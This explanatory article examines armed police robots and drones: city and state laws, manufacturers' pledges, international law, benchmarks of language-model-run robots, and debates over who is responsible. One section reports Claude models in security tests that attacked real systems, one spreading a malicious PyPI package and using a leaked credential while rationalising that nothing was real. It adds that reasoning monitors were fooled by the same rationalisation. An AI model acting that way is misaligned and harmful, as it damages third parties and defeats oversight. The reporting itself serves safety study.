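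Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had grown uncomfortable with it and with the precedent it set for cities that held their police less accountable. Dean Preston, who had opposed it from the start, wrote that there was "no place for killer police robots in our city", according to California Globe (2022). The supervisors responded to public pressure; neither the robots nor the evidence about them had changed during the week. That is a legitimate reason for elected politicians to change their minds, but it also means that a frightening attack could lead them to reverse themselves again.

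The San Francisco Police Department's (2023) policy, which took effect on 22 January, has one sentence on the subject: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contained that sentence in May 2026.

That sentence clearly forbids a repeat of Dallas but is less clear about the breaching charge. Police may use such a charge without intending to kill, as they did when they blew up Michael Grendell's house in Dixmont, Maine. If they meant only to disorient someone, they could argue that the charge was intermediate force and so not a "deadly force option", though they would learn only afterwards whether they were right.

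Drones are another gap in the ban, which the department's own slides describe as applying to remotely piloted ground vehicles. San Francisco police began flying drones regularly only about two years before Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, complained that the flights had outgrown the written policy and escaped oversight. Their concern was surveillance, and the department has not proposed arming the drones. But the ban was written around the robots the city owned in 2022 and barely addresses those it has bought since.

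### State and city rules in late 2026

A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. The law defines a dangerous weapon as something readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so it is doubtful whether pepper spray counts. It does not cover ground robots, and it does not apply to the school drones because the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings.

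North Dakota passed the best-known state law in 2015. Its sponsor, Rick Becker, wanted to ban all weapons on police drones, but an amendment backed by a police lobbyist limited the ban to lethal ones. Police can still fit a drone with a Taser, pepper spray or rubber bullets. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying any weaponised drone, with an exception for certain facilities on Wallops Island. Both laws apply only to drones, so they don't cover robots on treads.

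Several broader bills have failed or stalled. In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681 without a dissenting vote. The bill would have outlawed making, selling or operating a robot equipped with a weapon, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) quotes his statement that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal weapons to drive armed suspects into the open. According to the magazine, he was repeating the police lobby's argument almost word for word. The argument is a good one, though, because police in Lubbock had used this tactic days earlier and the gunman survived.

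In New York City, a 2021 bill would have stopped the police from using armed robots, or any robot in a way likely to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other cities. According to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, a later bill in the state legislature would ban civilians from arming robots but exempt police, while a Montana bill would apply to police as well. Another New York bill would bar police from using a robot in any manner that could potentially cause injury, according to BillTrack50's summary. A court that read this literally might find most existing police robots illegal, because even a 400-pound bomb-disposal robot can injure someone by rolling over their foot.

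#### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts has come closest to a general law. Its House of Representatives passed Bill H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, reported that the bill was with the Senate's Ways and Means Committee in June and that the formal session was due to end on 31 July.

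The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would ban robots that carry weapons, including chemical irritants and anything else designed to incapacitate. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in prison. People harmed by a violation could sue, and police would have to file quarterly reports on every use of a weaponised robot. Police facing an imminent threat of death or serious injury could use an armed robot "for the destruction of property", but not against the person making the threat. This exception is much narrower than the Daily Hampshire Gazette's summary suggests, which listed the police exceptions as bomb disposal and "imminent threats".

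The bill also makes it a crime for anyone, including police, to physically restrain someone with a robot. Applied to past cases, it would have strange results. The Dixmont police could argue that they were destroying a wall during an imminent threat, which the bill allows. In Lubbock, the tear gas and the robot that pinned Felix Delarosa to the ground would both have been illegal, although that standoff ended much better than the one in Dixmont.

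The legislators had good reasons for each clause, since restraining someone with a robot is dangerous and an explosive may be the only way through a door. But the bill regulates force according to its intended target, and an explosive used to breach a wall can be more dangerous to a person behind it than gas used directly on that person.

#### Atlanta's proposal

Atlanta city council member Liliana Bakhtiari has introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology (HALT) Act. It would stop the city from buying or accepting "weaponized AI systems and autonomous weapons technologies", according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate where to draw line* (2026). The act was still a proposal when the station reported on it on 12 October. Bakhtiari said the city was not considering such weapons but expected military technology to gradually reach local police.

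Bakhtiari also said the act would ban Taser drones like those an Axon executive had discussed earlier in the year. Whether it does will depend on its definitions, because a Taser drone with a human pilot is not autonomous and, according to its maker, not lethal. If the council wants to ban these drones, the act should explicitly name less-lethal weapons and remote control. The ban on *accepting* such systems is useful because police departments get some of their equipment as gifts or military surplus, which a rule about purchases alone would miss.

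#### What the EFF wants in a law

Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November that people across the country were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. Laws in North Dakota and Virginia make that an overstatement, but it is close to true for ground robots and less-lethal weapons.

In June the EFF had explained why it no longer considered San Francisco's ban an adequate model. It wanted laws to cover both drones and robots, and to forbid them from inflicting any bodily harm, whether with a bullet, pepper spray, a Taser or the machine's own weight. It also wanted governments not to buy armed models, and police to be barred from using general-purpose robots to hurt people. The last rule would cover Oakland's disrupter and the Dallas bomb, since both involved ordinary bomb-squad robots.

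### Three possible rules compared

Most of these laws and proposals use some combination of three rules: a ban on deadly force by robots, a ban on all force by robots, and a requirement that a human decide on each use of force. Each rule affects the cases differently.

| Rule | Dallas bomb | Gas from a robot, as in Lubbock | School drones | Software that fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadly force | Banned | Allowed | Spray allowed; high-speed ramming doubtful | Allowed with a less-lethal weapon |
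| No force at all | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A human decides each time | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

San Francisco's policy binds only the city's own police, so it would not apply to a private company that flew drones in a school there. The table shows each rule as if it bound everyone.

The human-decision rule is aimed most directly at the ED-209 problem. It would have changed nothing in Dallas or in the school pilot programs, where people already make the decisions, but it would prevent later changes, such as Mithril removing its human pilots to save a few seconds. The rule needs a careful definition, because an officer who tells a drone in advance to attack anyone holding a gun has made a decision of a sort, and so has a pilot who gets one second to agree with the software. A useful version would require a person to identify the target and approve force against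 that particular person, with enough time and a good enough picture to refuse.

A ban on deadly force has nearly the opposite strengths. It would have prevented the only killing of this kind in the United States, but on its own it would let software select people and fire a Taser at them. It also depends on predicting which uses of force will kill, which is hard for tactics such as ramming by the school drones.

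The total ban is the easiest to enforce because it avoids arguments about lethality or what counts as a decision. It also addresses the concern that police will use force more often when doing so is easier for them, for which Axon's own review found some evidence. But it would prohibit police from using robots to deliver tear gas, as in Lubbock, as well as bombs, as in Dallas. In a standoff where officers would otherwise go in with rifles, a remote-controlled robot with tear gas is probably safer for everyone, including the suspect.

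A city that wanted to keep that option could adopt the first and third rules together. This would forbid the Dallas bomb and any software that fires by itself, but still allow a person to use gas from a robot. It would also allow the school drones' pepper spray, so anyone who opposes those drones would need a separate rule for schools. In Dallas, the police would have had to wait longer or accept more risk to themselves, and if Johnson had broken out and killed someone, the ban would have been partly to blame. There has been only one killing like the one in Dallas in ten years, so it is hard to say how often the ban would lead to such a death, but probably very seldom.

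### What the makers have promised

In October 2022, the month of the Oakland controversy, six robot makers published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans for the robots where possible, and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

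Boston Dynamics has gone somewhat further. According to the ACLU of Florida, the company says it will revoke the licence of any customer that arms its robots. It also sent a representative to testify for the Massachusetts legislation in 2025. Both steps serve the company's interest as well as the public's, since a rifle on one robot dog would make people afraid of all of them, and a law would bind competitors that never signed the letter.

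Those competitors are the pledge's main weakness. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, has built a robot dog with a rifle and marketed it to the military. San Francisco's bomb squad uses Remotec robots made by Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor that did not sign either. The pledge is also limited to general-purpose robots, so it does not apply to a drone designed from the start to use pepper spray. It covers few of the robots that police have used for force, though it does cover the ones people find most alarming to look at.

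A company can also change its position on weapons. Skydio, an American company that supplies fleets of drones for police first-responder programmes, had given people the impression that it would not let the military arm its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong", including this. He thought it was misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses just because those uses seemed bad to them.

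The EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict any of its customers. That goes beyond what Bry said, because he was asked about the military and announced no plan to arm police drones. But the EFF is right that a police department's access to armed drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on legislation. Bry's argument also supports legislation, because if a drone maker should not decide who may use armed drones, elected legislators have to.

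### International law

Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer, was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016. That year, in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement*, he argued that the reasons to object to autonomous weapons are even stronger in policing than in war.

Heyns based his argument on the different rules for using force in war and in policing. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters simply for being enemy fighters. Police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, and may use serious force only against an individual who poses a threat, when nothing milder will work. Heyns thought this judgement required more personal involvement than most decisions in battle, so a machine that could lawfully be used in war might still be unfit for police work.

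He also appealed to dignity. On this view, a person the state is about to injure or kill has a right to have another human consider whether to do it, and software that reduces the person to sensor data violates that right even if its decision is correct. The objection extends to autonomous Tasers and pepper spray because people have a right to bodily integrity as well as to life.

If machines learn to judge threats better than officers do, the first part of Heyns's argument loses much of its force. The dignity argument would survive, but it would then have to justify some avoidable deaths, and it is not obvious that a man shot by a panicking officer has had his dignity respected. It would be understandable to prefer facing the more accurate judge, human or not. Heyns's conclusion is safer as a rule that holds until someone shows that such a machine exists.

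He accepted some automation. He thought technology can help people use force more precisely when they keep meaningful control, and that the law should then hold them to a higher standard because they had more control over the result. The Dallas bomb would pass his test of human control, though it would still have to meet the ordinary rules on necessity.

Governments have so far focused on military uses. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

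New international rules on autonomous weapons will probably not cover ordinary policing, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict, including military occupation. Its amended first article expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The rules could therefore apply to an autonomous gun above a checkpoint in occupied Hebron but not to the same gun above a street in Chicago. Governments could still include police, because the treaty lets them give a new protocol a wider scope.

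The rules of war would also be a poor substitute for rules on police robots, because they are sometimes stricter than the rules for police and sometimes looser. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement. Soldiers may shoot enemies who pose no immediate threat, which police may not do to suspects. For now, the international limits on an armed police robot are the general ones in human-rights law and the UN's 1990 principles on force and firearms, which governments wrote for human officers.

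## Robots controlled by language models

ED-209 is unintelligent, and so are most of the real machines described so far. The SGR-A1 sentry gun can check whether someone knows a password, and Omnilert's software looks for objects shaped like guns. Some newer robots run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many of these models can now interpret pictures as well as text, and a robot with a good one would probably notice that Kinney had thrown his gun away. That would correct ED-209's first error, but it would not necessarily make the robot safe to arm.

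### How a language model runs a robot

A traditional robot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. ED-209's rules might be to warn an armed suspect, count to 20 and fire. These rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations the programmer thought of. For example, a rule for when a suspect puts a gun down might not cover a suspect who throws it away.

A vision-language model converts a camera image and written instructions into the same kind of numerical code. A neural network trained on enormous amounts of text and pictures then predicts a suitable response. To control a robot, the system repeats a loop:

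1. The robot sends the model a new image, its instructions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model picks out what matters in the scene, such as a pistol on the carpet and a man with empty hands.
3. It chooses an action, such as staying where it is.
4. Other software turns that choice into movements of the wheels or joints.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* splits the control of a robot between a model that reasons and plans and another that turns images and language into movement. Nobody has to tell such a system that throwing a gun away is one way of putting it down, because it has learned how people use words from countless examples. But nobody can read its rule for deciding, and a change in the lighting or the wording can change its answer. Developers therefore keep some simpler safeguards outside the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection,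 from reasoning about whether an action is safe to systems that prevent collisions.

A model's performance also depends on how engineers connect it to the robot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier test. A police department that chose a robot for its well-known model would therefore know little about how well the robot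 worked.

### China's robot traffic police

Humanoid robots in police colours began directing traffic in several Chinese cities in 2026. The best-documented are in Hangzhou, where SUPCON Information, a local company, has deployed 15 since May. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a machine that stands 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, has jointed arms and moves on wheels instead of legs.

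The robots do make some decisions. They use cameras and radar to spot e-bike riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and issue a polite warning. According to SUPCON, they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, moving between set positions at the junction while the police monitor them from a central platform. They also answer questions about directions and parking. Their emergency function connects people to the local police, which Huntington Park's K5 could not do when it arrived.

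The robot's arm movements are mostly for show, since it makes standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights and drivers who obey it are obeying the lights. The same is true of Xiao'an, which started work in Jingzhou on 3 October, according to People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026). In July, Xinhua's *Humanoid robots guide traffic on Shanghai streets* (2026) showed two more outside an international AI conference, where they presumably also served as publicity. The gestures may still be useful, because drivers might pay more attention to a tall figure waving its arms than to a light.

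The robots have no guns and cannot arrest anyone. In *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, Popa (2026) notes that human officers still handle enforcement. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a Hangzhou officer directing rush-hour traffic on one side of a crossing while a robot worked on the other.

SUPCON says its robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, recognise violations with over 95% accuracy, and have helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line offences by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the Hangzhou police did not respond to its questions. If 95% accuracy means that one warning in 20 was wrong, about 8,500 warnings were undeserved. That error rate is tolerable when robots only issue reminders, but it would be terrible if they used force.

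The more spectacular Chinese humanoids are also less independent than they look. *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that the kung-fu routines of the Unitree G1, which became famous in late 2025, begin as recordings of human experts' movements. The robot needs excellent balance to reproduce them, but it does not have to choose a target.

### Walking, lifting and folding

The newest large test of how well language models control a humanoid used a simulated version of the same G1. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model ten household and industrial tasks. The model had five attempts to practice each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on that task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

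The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. All the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

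This pattern is worrying for police work because a robot that struggles with a limp shirt is far from able to handcuff a frightened man without hurting him, while firing a gun on a fixed mount takes almost no dexterity. For some time, shooting someone could be easier for a humanoid police robot than arresting them, although the law requires police to prefer the gentler option when it will work.

Robots are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best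 system can do in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% three months later. But Playground also describes robots as slow and most tasks on real robots as unsolved.

### Can the models recognise danger?

None of those tasks requires the robot to judge a person. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks come closer to this because they test whether a model understands how people get hurt.

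*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) evaluates robot constitutions, which are sets of rules in ordinary language that the model must apply when it chooses an action. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the desired behaviour, and constitutions generated from data did better than those written by people. The public could read such rules, unlike RoboCop's fourth directive, but a model can still misapply them.

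Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version from hospital injury reports. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short AI-generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must identify the likely injury, rate how severe it could be and judge whether a proposed action would help.

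The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were less good at the parts of the test that most resemble controlling a robot:

- Accuracy fell when the models had to recognise risks in video. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, though smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%.
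- Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury was off by about 0.75 seconds on average.
- When a model had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, it broke the stated limits in at least 38.6% of cases.

An error of 0.75 seconds may not matter when a robot is reaching for a coffee cup, but the SGR-A1's machine gun could fire about 12 rounds in that time.

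Jindal and colleagues also found that small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, and that letting a model reason for longer usually helped. People want machines like the school drones because they are fast, but giving the model less time to reason is likely to make its judgement worse.

These models are more than a year old, and their successors are probably much better. After extra training on just 200 examples, one of DeepMind's own models broke limits least often. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and flags impossible tasks, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that DeepMind's new reasoning model had improved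 at following safety instructions and at responding to people nearby.

A high score on the ASIMOV benchmarks would not qualify a robot to carry a weapon, because they treat injury as something to prevent. An armed police robot would sometimes be ordered to injure someone. It couldn't refuse every such order and still be useful as a weapon, but obeying all of them would be dangerous, so it would have to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. That is harder than recognizing that pills are harmful to toddlers.

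*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, tested language models on tasks that a robot might face, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show or whom to rescue, and varied the description of the person. Some answers were discriminatory, with models labelling "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away someone's mobility aid.

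The models in that study are old too, and developers have since put a lot of work into teaching models to refuse. The study is still a useful warning about bias. Officers often have a description of a suspect before seeing the person, and a robot that became more suspicious on reading the word "mute" would be most dangerous to someone who could not answer its challenge. People can also manipulate robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

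### Would a modern robot notice the dropped gun?

One view is that perception and common sense are improving so fast that ED-209's mistake will soon seem outdated. The pace has surprised people who know robots well. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of humanoid challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated what's possible". He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but a company did both using only cameras. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results by the fifth attempt.

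The opposing view, held by Missy Cummings, the robotics professor who doubted that AI could handle a security guard's ambiguous situations, and others, is that systems like these fail badly in situations unlike their training data. A neural network learns patterns from examples. It can seem to understand situations for which it has many examples, but its performance in those is a poor guide to what it will do in an unfamiliar one. Police constantly face unfamiliar situations, and few of the worst ones are recorded on video.

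In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest between four leading models, the models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But every model's score fell when the testers added noise to the camera image or partly blocked the lens, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nearly four times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

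The simplest version of Cummings's objection now looks too strong. Artificial Analysis changed the room and the lighting in every scored episode, and the best models still did well at several tasks. But the designers chose what to change, which no one does on a real street. The disagreement is over whether more training will keep shrinking the set of situations that confuse a model, or whether enough will always remain to make a weapon unacceptable. Progress on household tasks cannot settle this, because an average success rate is weak evidence about rare and dangerous cases.

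The optimists are probably right about the boardroom scene itself. A pistol on the floor of a bright room is easy to recognize, and a current model would usually notice it. The model could also look once a second for the remaining 15 seconds. If it missed the dropped gun in one look out of ten, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.1 to the power of 15, or one in a quadrillion. But errors are seldom independent. Glare on the lens or a black pistol on a black carpet could make the model miss the gun in all 15 looks, so the chance of a fatal error could be close to one in ten.

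A model can also repeat its own mistake. When the RoboColiseum testers removed the record of earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In the failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. A police robot would need a record anyway to take into account how an encounter began, but a record that starts with a false report of a gun could mislead the model throughout the encounter.

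### Intelligence without judgement

A robot with low intelligence cannot work out that the gun is gone, while one with bad judgement can work it out but explains the evidence away or carries on regardless. Even if the optimists are right about perception in general, more intelligence does not guarantee good judgement.

The best evidence that the two can differ comes from computer security tests rather than robots. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during such tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave the models access to the real internet.

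Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password or similar credential, which the model then used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it kept stating in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

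Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell when a system was real. It showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier part of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model did have the ability. In another experiment, the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

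Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real. This seems to show better judgement than Mythos 5's, although the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

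An armed robot could make the same kind of error. If it had been told the suspect had a gun, it might see his empty hands and conclude that the gun was in his waistband. This is an analogy, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to mount a cyberattack. But an armed police robot would not be in ordinary use either, since its instructions would tell it to expect danger and allow it to do harm. Demonstrations would also be risky. Kinney died in a mock arrest, and a robot that wrongly believed everything around it was staged might have less reason to hold its fire.

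Human officers also explain away evidence that someone is harmless, but developers can at least retrain a model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that more training on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic was cautious about the improvement because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the test was simulated, which was true this time.

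Greater intelligence may make bad judgement harder to catch. Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. An officer who had to approve a robot's shot could be misled in the same way. Unlike ED-209, a robot run by a language model could give the officer a fluent, plausible explanation of why a man with empty hands was still a threat.

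## Who answers when a machine harms someone

An officer might approve a robot's shot because its software gave a convincing reason, and afterwards feel more deceived than guilty. The programmers can say they never wrote a rule to shoot an unarmed man, and nobody can send the robot to prison. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such cases leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. In the few deaths that have reached court, the outcome has depended more on ordinary rules about fault and evidence than on how autonomous the machine was.

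### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to autonomous weapons. Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a machine that learns cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
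3. The people who send it out do not choose what it does either.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So when it does something terrible, no one is responsible.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

The second step comes from Matthias, who starts with ordinary machines. An instruction manual describes what a machine will do, so users who follow it take over control of the machine and responsibility for it. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement because no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping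 and then injures a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. The maker could not have removed all such mistakes in advance, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft run by AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system recognises the surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and the commander did not pick this target, so it is hard to blame either. Sparrow thinks the machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. But a machine capable of that would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war.

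He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too immature to bear the blame.

Sparrow's aircraft disregards a surrender that it has recognised, whereas ED-209 apparently fails to detect that Kinney no longer has his gun. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and a robot that fails to detect a surrender is much more like a stray shell. His argument applies more strongly to a robot run by a language model that detects that a man's hands are empty and then reasons that it should use force anyway.

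### Responsibility for taking the risk

One reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for deploying it, even if they could not have predicted the particular death. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as a basis for responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But we blame drunk drivers even though they did not know whom they would hit. If a robot misses one surrender in 1,000 and a city uses it on 5,000 people who surrender, the city should expect about five wrongful shootings, and not knowing which five does not excuse them.

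Sparrow replies that this would punish officers for acts they did not control. Convicting them of murder would be unfair for that reason, but convicting them of recklessly using a dangerous machine would not. The child-soldier comparison supports this, since most people think a commander who sends children into battle is more to blame for what happens, not less.

The reply works less well if the decision to deploy was reasonable. A robot that had passed demanding tests and made far fewer mistakes than officers do might still kill someone, and perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare this to the collapse of a well-built bridge, which we accept if the risk was as low as engineers could make it and fell fairly on everyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that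 this assumes a standard of reasonable care, which nobody has yet settled for AI. They also do not want engineers to set that standard alone.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. A police chief could do this before a robot went on duty. The chief would then have a strong reason to ask how it had been tested, though agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it.

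Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a gap in responsibility, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can include new kinds of machines. People can demand an explanation, insist on changes or take a machine out of service without first proving that it has a guilty mind. This is a good description of what a city should do after a wrongful shooting, but it is less satisfying as an account of blame, because a robot loses nothing when it is switched off.

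Some people may be willing to blame the machine anyway. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* put Sparrow's surrender case to people in the US, Japan and Germany, who were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that punishing a machine makes no sense. Whatever the philosophical merits, a city has a practical reason not to blame the robot if doing so makes people more lenient towards the company that built it.

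### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has conflated several problems. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, some of which existed long before AI. The examples here apply them to a police robot.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for an avoidable harm | Each engineer and officer had a reasonable excuse | Give someone the knowledge and power to prevent it, and tell them it is their job |
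| Moral accountability | The people involved cannot explain what they did | An officer cannot say why the robot treated a man as armed | Train users in how the system works and fails |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from the state | The city says that only its contractor understands the software | Keep the expertise, and the duty to explain, inside the public body |
| Active responsibility | People do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm | Engineers assume that safety is the police's concern | Set clear duties and reward people for raising problems |

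Technical fixes often disappoint because they address only part of accountability. Software that gives reasons for its decisions might help an officer explain a shooting, but it would not give anyone the power to stop one. Likewise, paying the victim does not tell the public what happened.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The first is that the whole system of people and machines responds to the reasons that matter, such as a suspect having given up. The second is that at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and cannot do, and knows that they will have to answer for it. A police department could check the second condition before buying a system by asking who that person is.

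### The moral crumple zone

When control is spread among many people, the blame may still fall on one of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the technology, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also tolerated blocked filters for weeks.

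In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the wrong response to a stall. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish argues that automation had left the pilots short of practice and then required them to take over in an emergency, which people do badly.

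The pilots made a serious mistake and had time to correct it, so the theory does not show that they were blameless. It is useful because it draws attention to the people who gave them such a difficult job.

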